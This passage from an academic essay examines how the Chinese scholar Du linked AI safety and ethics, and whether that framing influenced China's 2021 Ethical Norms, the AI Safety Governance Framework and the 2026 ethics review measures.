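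Xu doesn't cite Du, but the objection applies to ethical design and to the continual correction of bias that Lv and Du recommend. One can reply that, as Lv and Du write, the risk of bias comes both from the algorithm's technical properties and from the false appearance of neutrality that people give its results. Xu also traces some bias to the data and the developers, which involve human choices. A program for diagnosing melanoma has to generalize from the pictures it has, but nothing in statistics requires those pictures to show only white skin, so ethical criticism of that choice doesn't demand the impossible.

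Du has not made this reply in any documented text. Lv and Du submitted their paper about eight months before Xu's appeared. They supply only the premise about false neutrality, and I reconstructed the rest. In practice, Xu and Du are closer than the objection suggests, since envelopment resembles Du's 2016 proposal to limit where people use AI, and Lv and Du promise only to reduce bias.

Opacity is harder to address. Lv and Du want a medical system to explain each recommendation in detail, and the doctor to pass the explanation on to the patient. Xu points out that an explanation produced afterwards need not match how the model reached its result, so the doctor might give the patient an explanation that is plausible but wrong. It seems safer to ask engineers to provide for the right to reject the recommendation, because that right doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model.

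Xia raises a related doubt about building values into machines, arguing that much of human morality is practical skill that nobody has written down, such as how a carer's movements show patience, so neither rules nor training data can capture it. Xia also gives examples of machines that take instructions literally and miss the obvious intention. Those examples are dated, because current language models usually grasp such intentions, but the point about physical care is still a reason not to expect too much of ethical design in a nursing robot.

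Limits like these can also support Du's conclusion. *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, a paper in a Chinese computing journal, sorts safety problems by what anyone can prove about them. For some problems, engineers can prove in advance that a system is safe. For others, they can only discover after the fact that it is unsafe, and for the hardest, no method guarantees even that discovery. The paper places current AI below the hardest level, but recommends a shift from proof in advance to control during operation. People would restrict a system's permissions, isolate it, reverse its actions and keep a final off switch, and institutions would back up the technical checks.

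This is a more precise reason for wanting institutions than Du's appeal to unforeseeable risks, since it identifies the limit of engineering proofs. But it supports only part of Du's programme, because an off switch doesn't help a patient who follows a machine's advice without understanding it.

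## Has Du's framing shaped how the terms are used in China?

Chinese officials and researchers often mix safety and ethics in much the way Du does. They may have learned this from Du, or they may do it because 安全 is such a broad word or because they and Du work under the same government policy. Good evidence of Du's influence would be an author who cites Du on how the two terms are related, or a document that adopts something only Du had proposed.

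### Safety in ethics documents, and the reverse

A national expert committee on AI governance issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (新一代人工智能伦理规范) in September 2021. Much of it covers what English speakers would call safety. Under Article 3, people must be able to stop interacting with an AI system, or halt the system, at any time, so that AI always stays under human control. Under Article 12, developers should aim for reliability, controllability and resistance to interference, and under Article 17, suppliers should guard against systemic failures and be ready to help people intervene. These duties appear in the same list as fairness, privacy and responsibility.

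The Norms don't define 安全. Article 20 forbids using AI to endanger 国家安全, 公共安全 and 生产安全, which in English would probably be "national security, public safety and workplace safety".

China's national *AI Safety Governance Framework* (人工智能安全治理框架) starts from safety rather than ethics. The country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the revision keeps the original four parts (governance principles, safety risks, technical measures and safety guidelines) but classifies risks in more detail and adds principles for grading them.

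The framework puts ethics under safety, the reverse of the Norms. Its 2024 version divides the safety risks of using AI into four classes: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks (伦理域安全风险). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter covering early 2025, describes a commentary by a researcher at a state information-security centre. The researcher pointed to the 2024 version's provisions on value alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) and on loss of human control.

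Loss of control also falls under both ethics and safety. It is an ethical matter in the Norms, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies it as a growing concern in the revised safety framework.

The draft rules on ethics review, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments circulated in 2025, go further than the Norms because they assign people to do the checking. Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University, explained the draft in a Shanghai newspaper that October. Article 15 directs reviewers to consider fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, traceable responsibility, and staff qualifications. In practice, they would check whether a system's design is robust and whether someone monitors it once it is running. Article 21 requires experts to conduct a second review of highly autonomous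 decision systems used where people's safety or health is at risk.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft into English as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The translation's introduction describes the purpose more bluntly, saying that review committees are to confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. "Ethics" here therefore includes physical safety and political stability.

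Ten departments adopted the measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Chinese law firm Han Kun says they were published and took effect on 2 April. They are still officially a trial version. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that reviewers must focus on human well-being, fairness, and controllability and trustworthiness, so control is still a central part of ethics review.

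The industry newspaper 中国电子报 (*China Electronics News*) lists two other kinds of system that need expert review: those that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, and algorithms that can mobilize public opinion. Projects on the review list generally get a follow-up at least every six months. In May the ministry started a pilot programme in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks behind the programme.

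The final measures also encourage companies to use technical means against ethical risks. This is probably the part of these official documents closest to Du's case for combining engineering with ethical governance.

Official usage varies, however. Concordia AI notes that in a 2025 report, China's main economic planning agency wrote of "integrating safety and ethics" into AI research and applications, which treats them as two things that belong together. Around the same time, at a study session, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, put AI risks under public security, along with disaster prevention and food safety.

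### What researchers do with 安全

Researchers translate 安全风险 differently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used "security risks" in their 2021 paper on strong AI, while *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems* (2026) uses "safety risk". The later paper's English abstract opens with "AI safety" but then calls the same field "AI security", so the two papers don't show a shift from "security" to "safety".

Sources also differ on whether to call the national framework a "safety" or a "security" framework. SESEC uses "safety", while CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security". Jiang (2025) uses "safety" in the *China Daily* article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, but the page links to an earlier report with "security" in its headline.

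Chinese institutions can draw finer distinctions within 安全 when they need to. In a January 2026 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, separates AI 安全 from traditional network and data security. It argues that with AI the carriers of risk are more varied, testing is harder, and existing management methods are poorly suited.

Some ethicists have treated AI safety as part of their subject. Xie and colleagues selected 298 papers from two databases for their 2019 review of AI ethics. Their search terms for the ethics literature included 人工智能安全, which they translated as "AI security", along with "value alignment" and "friendly AI".

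The most recent example is a report on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from Fudan University in Shanghai, which appeared in English in June 2026 and in Chinese in July. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define AI ethics as the principles, value judgements and norms that guide the governance of "AI safety and risk". They thus treat safety as the problem and ethics as the response, as in Hou's summary of Du's 2016 article.

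Yang and colleagues think ethics is a weak response as it stands because, unlike law, it cannot bind anybody. People have tried to strengthen it by turning it into legislation, institutional rules and software, but they argue that none of these will be enough for superintelligence. They also reject the usual view of risk as an external event with a measurable probability, and think some of the worst risks arise from the relationship between a person and a machine. They discuss an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide, after which his father sued Google. They do not regard the case as simply a technical fault or a matter of the user's psychology.

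A case like this would be an ethical risk in Du's sense if the chatbot was working as designed, and a death is a safety failure by any ordinary standard. Du's remedy was to limit how intelligent machines become, whereas Yang and colleagues expect people to live alongside superintelligence and propose a kind of contract with it. Software would monitor the relationship for ethical friction, suspend any conflict it found, and leave the decision to people. Du is not among the authors or expert advisers named in the report's Chinese edition, although the advisers include philosophers from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

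### Who cites Du

Du's work has readers outside Du's circle. In April 2021, a philosophy of science journal published Wu Hong and Du's article, 人工智能伦理治理：从原则到行动 ("AI Ethical Governance: From Principles to Action"). By June, Liu Lu, Yang and Gao had cited it in an engineering journal, as the first reference in their paper on the ethical supervision of AI. They cited it only for its remark about industry overlooking ethical risk, not for a definition of safety or ethics.

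Xie and colleagues make fuller use of Du, crediting a 2015 work with two sets of remedies. The internal ones are the ethical design of AI products, ethical standards, and limits both on how intelligent the technology becomes and on where people use it if it is contentious or likely to cause 安全 problems. The external ones are a stronger sense of social responsibility among designers, better assessment and management of AI safety, and greater public acceptance of AI.

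In Hou's summary, the 2016 article proposes only ethical design and limits on machines, which suggests that Du turned to institutions later. If Xie and colleagues are right, Du was already combining these internal remedies with institutional ones by 2015. They cite a 2015 article on the ethics of robot applications, but the internal remedies they describe match Hou's summary so closely that they may have meant the 2016 article and cited the wrong one. Whichever article they meant, Du's early programme already included safety assessment and professional responsibility.

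The review also shows that Du had some standing in the field. Xie and colleagues counted 26 national research projects related to AI ethics between 2002 and 2017, including one by Du from 2015. Ten years later, Du organized the themed set of papers on ethical governance discussed earlier.

The 2016 article matters most here because it is explicitly about AI safety. Searches for its title turned up no work that cites it except Hou's survey, but such searches can easily miss Chinese journal articles.

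There is also no evidence that Du drafted a standard or advised the government on AI. Du may still have done either, since the 2021 Norms name only the committee that issued them. But accounts of how AI safety entered Chinese policy emphasize other people. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and to international meetings such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. They single out Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. All three are prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's list of the association's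 founding members doesn't include Tongji University.

### Influence, vocabulary or policy

The case for influence depends on resemblance and timing. Du was writing about AI safety and ethical design by 2016, before any of the official documents above. Du argued in 2017 that people must bear responsibility for what robots do, and the 2021 Norms hold humans ultimately responsible. But Xie and colleagues reported in 2019 that scholars generally thought robots incapable of moral responsibility, so the committee could have taken the idea from many other scholars.

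Du's proposal to cap machine intelligence is a better test of influence because it is more unusual. The Norms give people the right to stop an AI system but set no limit on how capable it may become. Xie and colleagues come close to Du, concluding that researchers should energetically develop today's specialized AI but that strong AI, with general abilities, should face restrictions. They may have taken this from Du, whose limits they had just described, but they also discuss the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Even if they did take it from Du, Du would have influenced a policy recommendation, not the meaning of "safety" or "ethics".

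Translators hesitate between "safety" and "security" because 安全 covers both. That doesn't explain why safety appears in ethics documents, since 安全 does not mean "ethics". English has separate words for safety and security, yet English-language documents also mix safety with ethics. Xie and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI principles list reliability alongside fairness and privacy, and that a United Nations report on robot ethics includes safety among its basic principles. Because the mixture also occurs outside China, neither the Chinese word nor Du's framing can be the whole explanation.

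A shared policy setting explains more of the evidence than Du's framing does. According to their own text, the Norms carry out the government's 2017 AI plan, which Hou says already gave ethics a strong role. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces the 2026 measures to a 2022 policy on the ethics of science and technology and to general rules on ethics review from 2023. Each document builds on earlier ones, and Du's influence isn't needed to explain the sequence.

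The setting may also explain why human control appears under both ethics and safety. The science and industry ministries have handled AI ethics as part of research governance, while a cybersecurity committee wrote the safety framework. Each body would naturally put the same concern under its own heading. This is an inference, and the division isn't strict, since the industry ministry also has a committee working on AI safety standards.

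The dates that can be checked often suggest that Du was following policy. The Norms called for "agile governance" (敏捷治理) in 2021, more than three years before the editor's note that praised ethical governance for its agility. Du's article on the ethics review of AI appeared in 2024, a year after the government's general rules on ethics review. The phrase most closely associated with Du's later work, "ethical risk", was in the title of a state-funded project from 2020, so it could have come from the funder as easily as from Du.
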